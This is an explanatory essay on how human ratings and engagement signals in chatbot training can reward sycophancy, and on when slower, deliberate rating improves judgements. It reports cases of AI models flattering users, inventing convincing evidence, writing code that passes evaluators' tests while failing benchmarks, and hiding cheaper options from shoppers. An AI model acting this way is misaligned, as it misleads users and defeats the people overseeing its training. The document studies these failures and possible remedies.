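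In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and predicted which way behaviour changed. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for responses that agree with the user, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. In the business-plan example, a penalty of one point would hold flattery at 50%. The penalty does not remove the original flattery, and developers need a reliable way to detect agreement to apply it.

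### Approval without correctness

For questions with a known answer, researchers can check whether people's approval and a model's accuracy rise together. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) did this with two small language models. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and could run tests on the programs.

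For the first model, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
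|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators did not put less effort into judging the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and averaged slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

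The trained models' errors were harder to find. After training, the question-answering model still invented evidence, but more convincingly, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to read, so they relied on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark tests. The original model's program for the same problem was easier to read and passed 58.3% of the benchmark tests.

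When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests the reward caused the problem, rather than training itself. But giving the original raters more time to deliberate might not have solved it. The first reward model in the table learned from people who had no time limit, and the model trained on it still became more misleading. That reward model may have copied their judgements poorly, or the evaluators may have lacked the information they needed.

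The models in this experiment are several generations old, but later work has found related effects. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on preference data raised a measure of how firmly a model committed to its claims by about 0.10 on each of two test sets not used in training. The model's reported belief in those claims hardly changed. Since raters tend to treat an assertive tone as a sign of accuracy, training on their preferences could plausibly produce this result.

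In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), researchers trained models to win approval from simulated audiences in three tasks, including sales and social media. Small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception, disinformation and harmful rhetoric. Because the models were trained to persuade an audience rather than help a user, the experiment is better evidence of what competition for approval can do than of what happens to an ordinary assistant.

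### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The company rolled out the update, a new version of GPT-4o, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

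OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

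The company did not give the weights of its reward signals, but an invented example shows how a modest change could have a large effect. Suppose the main signal favours a critical review by one point, and thumbs-up data favour a flattering one by two. If the thumbs-up data have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the combined gap in favour of flattery is

(1 − w) × (−1) + w × 2 = 3w − 1

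At w = 0.2, the gap is −0.4, so criticism still earns the higher combined reward. At w = 0.4, the gap is +0.2, so flattery does. With a training strength of β = 5, a model that starts out flattering half of all founders would end up flattering 12% of them at w = 0.2 and 73% at w = 0.4.

The company released the new version after its evaluations on fixed sets of prompts looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small group of users tried it. The A/B test measured thumbs-up ratings, choices between two responses, and usage. Most of these are momentary judgements, similar to the ones the new reward had encouraged, so the results were likely to look good whether or not users would have approved of the change on reflection.

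Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against positive signals from users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery.

The company called its explanation an early assessment. It introduced the changes together and did not report any experiment that removed them one at a time, so although thumbs-up data probably contributed, we can't tell how much.

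On 2 May 2025, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let some users opt in to an early test phase. It did not say it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which it called often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

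These measures mostly add other people's judgement to users' first reactions. The early test phase might produce more considered opinions from users, but the company did not describe asking them again after they had acted on the model's advice.

### Why heavy use can be misleading

People can keep using something that makes them worse off, so usage isn't necessarily a better measure than ratings. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can happen on platforms that offer posts or videos one after another. They compare such a platform to a host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

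Their model divides the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a deliberate "system 2". System 2 values each item at v on average until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. The expected number of items in a session is

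T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected net value to system 2 is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items that system 2 wanted, and the second covers the items the user consumed after system 2 wanted to stop. System 2 can foresee this, so the user stays away from the platform if S would be negative.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content harder to put down.

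| Chance p that an item appeals to system 1 | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Sessions get longer until they have no net value, and then the user suddenly leaves. A platform could also have reached 20 items per session by improving its content, with p = 0 and q = 0.95, and those sessions would be worth 20 to the user. The platform cannot distinguish the two cases from session length, so it could make users worse off even if it cared only about their welfare.

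Some appeal to system 1 can help the user if more tempting items are also somewhat more valuable. Suppose the average value v in the example above is 2 + 0.4p instead of 2. Net value then peaks at 11 when p is 0.5, with sessions of 11 items. But the platform would get its longest sessions, about 24 items, by raising p to 0.93, where net value is zero again.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's wishes as the person's actual preferences, but some of those wishes, such as the resolution to watch documentaries, may not be. Chatbot ratings also differ from scrolling, because a user has to choose to press thumbs-up. The Kleinberg model applies most directly to the usage figures in an A/B test, which could rise because people find a chatbot helpful or because they find it hard to stop talking to it.

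*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested for such a difference on Twitter. In February 2023, the study recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One was the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, ranked by predicting actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

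The table compares the algorithm's selection with the most recent tweets, in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets typically differ.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

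Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. But participants liked its choices only slightly more overall, and liked its political choices less. Optimising for engagement therefore failed specifically on political content, which the overall average did not show.

The researchers then re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets for each person by that person's stated wishes. The resulting top ten contained less anger and partisanship than the algorithm's selection. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. People may prefer hearing from their own side even when asked directly, so replacing clicks with survey answers can introduce a different bias.

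Participants answered the survey questions about some twenty tweets in a row, without a deliberation procedure, so their answers were not considered judgements in the sense used here. They answered a better question than whether a tweet would hold their attention, but they might have changed their answers after thinking about what they wanted from Twitter. Milli and colleagues also note that their sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and that they observed each timeline at only one point in time.

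### Rating advice after seeing what it leads to

Much of the value of a chatbot's advice depends on what happens after the conversation ends. A customer who gives a shopping chatbot five stars before buying anything is partly rating a guess about how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has influenced that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, which shows raters a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

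They distinguish two ways to value a conversation. The *foresight value* is the benefit that the user expects, given what they believe after the conversation. The *hindsight value* is the benefit expected according to a separate world model, a program that predicts what the user's decision would actually lead to. In simplified notation,

foresight value = average of U(s) over the states s that the user believes in

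hindsight value = average of U(s) over the states s that the world model predicts

where s is the real situation, such as which features a television has, and U(s) is the benefit the user gets from acting in it.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot's product data don't list the resolution of the cheapest one. Buying that television is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. An honest chatbot tells the customer that the resolution isn't listed, and the customer leaves. A misleading chatbot claims that the television has 8K, and the customer, now 95% sure that it does, buys it. The world model, which doesn't take the conversation as input, assigns a 30% probability to the television having 8K.

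| Chatbot's answer | Customer's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution not listed | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| It has 8K | Buys | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 |

Training on foresight rewards the false claim, while training on hindsight penalises it, because the chatbot's wording can change what the customer buys but not the television itself. Simulated outcomes therefore remove the reward for raising false hopes, provided that the world model's prediction does not depend on what the chatbot said.

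This can work even if the world model is somewhat inaccurate. If it estimated the chance at 45%, the false claim would still have a hindsight value of −0.10. But a large enough error could make training favour the false claim over the honest answer. At 60%, for example, the claim's value would be 0.20. Even then, the chatbot couldn't earn more reward by making the customer more hopeful about the same purchase.

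The simulation also has to run long enough to include the consequences that matter. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as the simulated period grows. For example, if each step counts 10% less than the one before and rewards vary by at most 1, stopping after 20 steps can change the comparison between two chatbots by up to about 1.1, and stopping after 50 steps can change it by up to about 0.05. This assumes that the simulated steps are accurate.

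### The training loop

The researchers tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. For shopping, the loop ran as follows:

1. A program picked a type of product, three options with different prices and features, and a requirement for the customer. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them.
2. A simulated customer talked to the chatbots of two stores and decided what to buy, if anything.
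3. The world model revealed the outcome. In the "partial hindsight" version, the customer learned only whether the product they had bought met the requirement. In the "oracle" version, they got all the information about the outcome.
4. The customer said which store had given better service.
5. The researchers used these preferences to train the chatbot, either through a reward model or directly on the pairs of conversations.

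For comparison, they trained other chatbots with ordinary immediate feedback, which leaves out the third step. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, served as the customer, the judge and the world model, and produced 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice.

With immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose during training while their real benefit fell. After training, a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B produced an average customer satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Liang and colleagues defined true utility as −1 for a product that did not meet the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and, for a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. With partial hindsight, true utility rose to 0.18. It was still 0.12 when Llama-2-7B itself predicted the outcomes, which supports the claim that the model predicting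 outcomes need not be very accurate.

A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), measured how often chatbots made positive claims that their information did not support. After training for immediate user satisfaction, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the chatbot had no information about the fact, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when its information was unfavourable.

Partial hindsight can still reward a chatbot for leaving out information. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one and called it the only match. The customer bought it and found that it had adjustable racks. By the researchers' measure, the purchase had a true utility of 770/950, or 0.81, but the customer had no reason to complain because they never learned about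 the cheaper one.

### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people. Both used Llama-3-8B, one trained with immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight. They randomly assigned ten people to each chatbot in each of ten shopping scenarios. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about features and prices before deciding whether to buy.

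After deciding, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, while the others received no new information. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers counted returns as regret.

| Measure | Immediate feedback (standard RLHF) | Hindsight simulation (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
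| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings differed by 0.05 points, with a standard error of about 0.14, which was too small a difference to show which chatbot was better. An A/B test based on those ratings would have found the two roughly equal, even though one left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

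Once participants learned the outcome, the average rating of the standard chatbot fell by more than a point. The study had no retest group, but the RLHS chatbot's average rating hardly changed between the two occasions, so simply asking people again probably did not cause the drop. This check is imperfect because RLHS users received good news more often, which could have offset a general tendency to give lower ratings the second time.

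These results come from real people, but the preferences used to train the chatbots came from a simulated judge. In a separate check, Liang and colleagues gave ten of the training scenarios to 30 people each and compared the majority's choice of store with the judge's. The choices matched in all ten scenarios. With so few scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 74%, and a majority vote doesn't show how many people disagreed.

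The tasks also had answers that anyone could check. The researchers had told participants that they needed a television with 8K resolution, which a television either has or lacks. Participants were not spending their own money or working out what they wanted. The business plan is similar in one respect, because a world model could predict from the cash table that the company would run out of money in the seventh month. If a user is wondering whether to leave a marriage, a world model would have to predict how they will feel about the decision years later, and the rater would have no simple requirement to check that prediction against.

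Buyers in the study received a new fact between the two ratings. Nobody gave them extra time or asked them to reconsider their priorities. The results are therefore good evidence that missing information can distort immediate ratings, but they provide little evidence about the effect of reflection. To test that, researchers could add a group that spends a few minutes reconsidering the conversation without learning the outcome.

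## What deliberation costs and when it improves judgement

With 1,000 minutes of raters' time, a developer could collect 1,000 one-minute judgements of the two business-plan reviews, or 50 twenty-minute judgements made with the cash table open. The developer wants to know what raters prefer after checking, but 50 judgements give only a rough estimate of that. The 1,000 quick judgements give a much more precise estimate of what raters prefer at first sight, and this estimate can be closer to their considered preference if first impressions shift the result only slightly.

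### How large a bias justifies slower labels

Suppose the developer wants to estimate the share of raters who would prefer response A on reflection. The expected squared error of the estimate is roughly

error = bias² + 0.25/n

Here bias is the average difference between the share calculated from the labels and the share on reflection, and n is the number of independent raters. The second term is the sampling error, which equals p(1 − p)/n for a share p. The value of p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when raters split evenly.

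If the slow labels have no bias, their error is 0.25/50, or 0.0050. The error of the quick labels depends on how far first impressions move the share.

| Bias of the quick labels | Error of 1,000 quick labels | Error of 50 slow labels | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0003 | 0.0050 | Quick |
| 5 points | 0.0028 | 0.0050 | Quick |
| 8 points | 0.0067 | 0.0050 | Slow |
| 10 points | 0.0103 | 0.0050 | Slow |

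If the budget covers either 1,000 quick labels or 50 slow ones, the two methods do equally well when the quick labels' bias is about 7 percentage points. With ten times the budget, the break-even bias falls to about 2 points. Extra labels reduce the sampling error but not the bias, so the case for slow labels gets stronger as the budget grows.

The break-even point depends on only two quantities:

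break-even bias = 0.5 × √(extra minutes per label / total minutes)

The break-even bias depends on how much longer the slow judgement takes, not on the length of the quick one. The calculation therefore also works for long texts, which usually take more than a minute to compare. If a quick comparison takes five minutes and a slow one takes 24, then 1,000 minutes are enough for 200 quick labels or about 42 slow ones, and the break-even bias is still about 7 points. The table gives the break-even bias for other amounts of time.

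| Extra time per slow label | 1,000 minutes in total | 10,000 minutes | 100,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 3.2 points | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 19 minutes | 6.9 points | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 59 minutes | 12.1 points | 3.8 | 1.2 |

Working in minutes avoids assuming a wage. If the developer pays the same hourly rate for both kinds of label, the comparison is the same in money. If the slow work needs an accountant who costs three times as much per minute, the budget buys only about 17 slow labels, and the break-even bias rises from 7 points to 12.

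The relevant bias is the net movement between the two responses, not the number of raters who change their minds. In the hypothetical study with a retest group, slow labels would be worth buying if most changes went from A to B, making the net movement 10 points larger than in the retest group. If the changes cancelled out, the developer would do far better with 1,000 quick labels.

Sometimes the developer only needs to know which response most raters would prefer on reflection. Suppose 45% would choose A, and first impressions add 8 points. Raters judging quickly would then choose A 53% of the time, and the majority of 1,000 quick labels would be wrong about 97% of the time. The majority of 50 slow labels would be right about 75% of the time. If first impressions add only 3 points, 48% of raters would choose A quickly, and the majority of 1,000 quick labels would be right about 90% of the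 time, more often than the majority of 50 slow ones. A small bias does little harm to this decision unless it moves A's share across 50%.

Slow labels may also be biased. For example, raters who have spent twenty minutes with a spreadsheet might give the finances too much weight. If this shifts their answers by 3 points, the break-even bias for the quick labels rises only from 6.9 points to 7.5 with the smaller budget, but from 2.2 to 3.7 with the larger one. With an unlimited budget, sampling error disappears, and the developer should choose the less biased method. A developer who spends a lot on labels therefore has the most reason to find out whether deliberation improves them.

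The formula also covers only one question. A thousand quick labels could cover a thousand different business plans, and a reward model trained on them would see many more kinds of plan than one trained on fifty. (Developers can also mix the two, and use a few slow labels to correct many quick ones.)

### Costs beyond the raters' time

Raters who are paid for twenty minutes may not spend all of that time thinking. In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) had students choose the best of four cars or apartments. Some had to think for three minutes before choosing, and others could choose as soon as they were ready. The first group said they had needed 37 seconds on average, and the second group took 23. In the first group, 59.4% chose the best option, compared with 56.9% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the compulsory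 three minutes seems not to have improved the students' choices.

A rater who has to spend twenty minutes on two reviews may decide in two minutes and look at their phone for the rest. Paying raters to do a task, such as working out from the cash table when the money runs out, probably makes more sense than setting a minimum time.

Tasks like this are tiring. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment with a one-dollar charge, the share of conflicts that people left unresolved roughly doubled between their first opportunity and their last. A rater who checks the first business plan carefully may only skim the tenth, while the developer still pays for that judgement and trusts it as a considered one.

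Some people will drop out before finishing the task. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* describes an online experiment in which some participants had to wait and think before deciding whether to punish someone, while others could decide at once. Of the 646 participants, 78 (12%) dropped out early. That figure covers both groups, so it doesn't show that waiting caused anyone to drop out.

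Even a moderate dropout rate can seriously bias the results if the raters who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose 40 of 100 raters would prefer A after checking the figures. If ten of those 40 find the spreadsheet tedious and quit, and nobody else does, A gets 30 of the remaining 90 votes, or 33% instead of 40%. This error of almost 7 points is about as large as the bias that justified the slow labels.

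Long tasks can also skew who does the work before it starts, because the people who sign up may have more free time than other raters or may like checking figures. A developer can adjust for age or education, but has no record of how patient the people who didn't sign up are.

Delay matters more when the procedure includes a night's rest or a wait for real consequences than when raters can all deliberate at the same time in one session. By the time the developer collects the considered judgements, it may have a newer model that makes different mistakes.

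Asking people the same thing twice also changes how they answer. In *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009) told some students to think hard about each of several paintings and others to go with their first impression. At first, the deliberators took 3.9 seconds per painting and the others took 2.3. When both groups rated the same paintings again about fifty minutes later, the deliberators' time fell to 2.3 seconds, even though they still had instructions to deliberate. They may have remembered their earlier thoughts or stopped making the effort.

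Raters can also carry habits over to new questions. A rater who has just found a fatal shortfall in one plan's cash table will probably check the cash table first in the next plan. This may improve the next judgement, but the developer can no longer treat that judgement as a first impression.

### Weighing several pieces of evidence

These drawbacks might be acceptable if deliberation reliably improved judgement. Researchers can test this most easily on choices that have a right answer. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, asked people to choose between two imaginary stocks 60 times. Each time, four experts predicted whether each stock would do well or badly, and the screen showed how often each expert had been right. One group was told to decide spontaneously and as quickly as possible, and the other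 to take their time and reflect. The analysis covered 128 people.

One of the tasks shows why these choices can be difficult. Call the stocks X and Y. The most accurate expert expected both to do well, so that prediction did not help. The second expert, who was right 79% of the time, favoured Y. The third and fourth, who were right 73% and 63% of the time, favoured X. If the experts make their mistakes independently, X is the slightly better choice, which is easy to miss because the second expert is more accurate than either of the other two. The odds that the second expert is right are 0.79/0.21, or about 3.8 to 1, while the other two together have odds of (0.73/0.27) × (0.63/0.37), or about 4.6 to 1.

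People in the deliberate group chose the better stock 91% of the time, compared with 87% in the quick group (p = .003), so they made nearly a third fewer mistakes. They took about 65% longer per choice (9.2 seconds compared with 5.6) and were not noticeably more confident.

Deliberation also did not seem to change how people decided. Forst and Glöckner compared several models of decision-making with people's choices, response times and confidence. A model in which people combine all the clues at once, partly automatically, fitted most participants best whether they were deliberating or not. Forst and Glöckner suggest that deliberation can help people rule out misreadings and slips, and they cite an eye-tracking study in which instructions to deliberate mainly made people double-check more.

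If deliberation mainly catches slips, asking more people might work just as well. Five quick choices take about 28 seconds in total, the same as three deliberate ones. If people make mistakes independently, a majority of five quick choosers would be right 98.2% of the time, and a majority of three deliberate choosers 97.7%. In this experiment, then, deliberation improved individual choices but wasn't a better use of time. That would change if most people made the same mistake on the same task, such as following the second expert, because the majority would then be wrong.

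The stock task is also simpler than judging a chatbot's answers. Participants had everything they needed in a small table on the screen, and a formula determined the best choice. The business-plan rater has to find the relevant number first, and has no formula for weighing a cash shortfall against good prose.

### The claim that it is better not to think

For a time, some psychologists argued that conscious deliberation makes complicated choices worse. Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues (2006) proposed in *On Making the Right Choice* that people do better if they turn their attention to something else and leave the decision to unconscious thought. In the standard experiment, people read twelve facts about each of four cars, one at a time. One group then thought about the cars for three minutes while the other did a word puzzle. Afterwards, everyone chose a car, and the right answer was the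 one with the most good features.

In six early experiments by supporters of the theory, 62% of the people who had done an unrelated task chose the best option, compared with 31% of those who had deliberated. If the same held for raters, developers could give them an unrelated task, such as a crossword, instead of asking them to deliberate for twenty minutes with a spreadsheet.

But later evidence did not support the effect. Acker (2008), in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, repeated the experiment with 98 students and concluded that unconscious thought does not necessarily lead to better choices. Acker also combined the results of 17 experiments. Only five had found a statistically significant advantage for distraction, and those five had the largest effects but the smallest samples.

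Nieuwenstein and colleagues then ran a much larger test, with 399 students and the conditions the theory's supporters had recommended. Each student made one choice after deliberating and another after a word puzzle. They chose the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% of the time after the puzzle (p = .30). For first choices alone, the rates were 55.6% after deliberating and 55.2% after the puzzle. By one statistical measure, the data were about eight times as likely if distraction had no advantage as if it had the advantage earlier experiments suggested.

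The researchers also combined 61 results from this kind of experiment. Distraction had a small average advantage of 0.15 standard deviations, but the smaller and less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which often happens when journals publish surprising results and reject dull ones. Correcting for the missing studies reduced the advantage to 0.018, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replication Index's *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (2022) reports that publications on the theory have slowly fallen since 2011, while citations have kept rising.

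These failures remove an argument against deliberation without showing that it helps. Students who thought about the cars for up to three minutes did no better than students who searched for words in a puzzle. Nieuwenstein and colleagues think people had made up their minds while reading the facts. The deliberators may then have searched their memories for reasons to support their choice.

Only the names and pictures of the cars stayed on the screen during those minutes, so participants could not go back and count the good features. A rater who can reread both reviews and open the cash table is in a better position, because they might find something that contradicts their first impression. Thinking harder about two reviews from memory would probably help as little as it did with the cars.

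### Giving reasons for a matter of taste

Developers who want careful judgements sometimes ask raters to explain them. For matters of taste, this can make the judgement worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences for strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed with the experts less than students who only tasted them. In a second study, 243 students considered which university courses to take. Students who analysed their reasons, and students who assessed every feature of every course, made choices that matched expert opinion less well than the choices of students who did neither.

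Wilson and Schooler give a different explanation for each kind of exercise. People who look for reasons may settle on ones that do not deserve much weight. People who go through every feature may find something good and something bad about each option, and so see less difference between them. A rater who fills in a long form before comparing two poems could have either problem.

But it is not obvious that a student who disagrees with a jam expert has made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept this objection in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, and point out that people have no reason to worry about experts as long as they are happy with their own choices. They therefore measured whether people stayed happy with what they chose.

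Forty-three female students looked at five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including two captioned photographs of cats. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others answered questions about their studies and career plans. All of them then rated the posters and chose one to keep, with nobody watching. About three and a half weeks later, a researcher phoned to ask whether they had hung the poster up, whether they planned to keep it, and how much they liked it.

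Of the students who had not given reasons, 95% took one of the paintings, compared with 64% of those who had. The students who had given reasons also reported being less satisfied when phoned, by about half a standard deviation (p = .02). Wilson and colleagues suggest that it is easier to say why a joke is funny or a haystack is dull than to explain the appeal of a Monet. In their account, people then adopt the opinion that their reasons support, and gradually return to their usual taste over the following weeks.

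Just before choosing, the students who had given reasons liked the poster they were about to take at least as much as the others liked theirs, so an immediate rating would not have revealed the problem. Among students who took a painting, those who had given reasons were also less satisfied later, so choosing a worse poster may not fully explain the difference. The experiment can't settle this because only 40 students were interviewed by phone, and only six of them had taken a humorous poster after giving reasons.

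The poster study shows that the label "considered" can mislead. Writing reasons for a few minutes is a form of deliberation, so a developer would naturally call the result a considered judgement. But a few weeks later, the students who wrote reasons were less attached to their judgement than the students who had judged quickly. For a picture that someone will look at every day, living with it for a month is arguably a better procedure than writing reasons.

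People who know a subject well may be less likely to distort their judgements by analysing their reasons. Wilson and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people did not. The knowledgeable people came up with reasons that fitted together and matched their existing views. Similarly, a poet who explains a preference between two poems may distort it less than someone who seldom reads poetry.

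Deliberation might also make judgements of taste less stable. In five experiments, Nordgren and Dijksterhuis had students rate the same things twice, usually about fifty minutes apart, on a hidden 50-point scale. The table shows the average difference between the two ratings in the first four experiments.

| What students rated | Students | After deliberating | After a first impression | p-value |
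|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 32 | 7.9 | 5.8 | .05 |
| Paintings | 73 | 3.8 | 3.1 | .05 |
| Jellybeans | 60 | 4.7 | 3.2 | .03 |
| Apartments with nine features | 90 | 6.6 | 5.2 | .04 |
| Apartments with three features | 90 | 4.5 | 4.9 | Not significant |

The jellybean experiment had a third group with no instructions about how to judge. Their ratings differed by 3.4 points, close to the figure for first impressions, so deliberation caused the difference between the other two groups. In the fifth experiment, everyone deliberated about Chinese characters. Students who considered only symmetry gave more consistent ratings (differing by 5.6 points) than those who considered five qualities (7.3 points). Nordgren and Dijksterhuis think that deliberation makes people weigh features differently from one occasion to the next, and that this matters more when there are many features.

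These results are weaker than the near-agreement across the table's five rows might suggest. The samples were small, and several p-values are right at the usual threshold of .05. The test of whether deliberation did more harm with nine features than with three fell just short of significance (p = .06). Deliberation took only about two to eight seconds per item on average, so the experiments show little about what twenty minutes would do. The failed replications concerned a different claim by some of the same researchers and do not refute this one, but they are a reason to want a larger study.

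A rater can also be consistent without judging well, for example by always preferring the longer answer. The paintings experiment included a rough check on quality, because half of the pictures came from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and half from the Museum of Bad Art in Boston. Deliberators were less consistent and no better at telling the two groups apart.

If deliberation does add random error, it also affects the cost comparison, because random errors pull the measured share towards 50%. Suppose 70% of raters would prefer one of two poems, but each rater gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Then 66% of the labels will favour that poem. Buying slow labels to remove a 4-point bias would be pointless if they introduced another of the same size.

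### Moral conflicts and opposing reasons

Chatbots also answer questions on which people's moral views conflict, such as whether to report a friend's fraud. Waiting does not seem to change people's judgements on these questions much unless they also encounter a reason to change their minds.

Researchers showed this in four experiments, published in 2023, using two versions of the trolley problem. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can pull a lever to divert it to a track where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man in front of it. Most people accept pulling the lever but not pushing the man.

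Some participants judged how acceptable the action was immediately, while others first waited two minutes, considered arguments for the usual answer, or considered arguments against it. Neither the wait nor the supporting arguments made a difference on their own. Opposing arguments led to less typical judgements, whether people considered them at once or after a delay. The effect was mostly limited to the switch version, and was strongest when people had two more minutes between considering the arguments and judging. People may be less willing to reconsider the footbridge case because they feel more strongly about it.

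A 2012 experiment by Paxton and colleagues also suggests that argument and time matter in combination. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument defending two siblings who had committed incest. Those who read the strong argument judged the siblings' behaviour more acceptable, but only if they had two minutes to reflect before answering. Time seems to have helped people tell whether the argument they were given was a good one.

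The trolley experiments compared different groups, so they do not show how many individuals would have reversed an earlier judgement. A less typical judgement is also not necessarily better. If opposing arguments alone can move people away from the usual answer, a developer who chooses the arguments can influence the result. A fair procedure would have to give raters the best reasons on both sides, including any that support their first answer.

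Deliberation may also change people's reasons without changing how many choose each option. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports three studies that separately measured how much people respond to consequences, how much they respond to moral rules, and how reluctant they are to act at all. In dilemmas like the trolley problem, thinking about reasons had no detectable effect on whether people favoured the greater good over the rule. But in all three studies it made people more sensitive to moral rules. A developer who looked only at the share of raters choosing each option on one dilemma would conclude that deliberation had no effect, though the same raters might now answer differently on a dilemma with other stakes.

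Rehren (2020), in a thesis at Duke University, compared the stability of several kinds of moral judgement over time. When people's judgements changed, the change was hard to attribute to new reasons. A changed moral judgement therefore needs to be compared with a retest baseline, just as a changed choice between two kidney patients does.

### Which questions repay the extra minutes

The case for deliberation is strongest when the answer depends on a fact that raters can check, as it did for the shoppers Liang and colleagues studied. One person can also look up such a fact for everybody, which saves effort.

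Suppose one rater spends twenty minutes with the cash table and writes a short note about the shortfall. The remaining 980 minutes let 490 other raters spend two minutes each on the reviews and the note. If the note removes the bias as well as private checking would, the error is 0.25/490, or about 0.0005, which is a tenth of the error of 50 slow labels for the same money. But a mistake in the note would mislead all 490 raters. AI-written critiques could make such notes cheaper, with the same risk.

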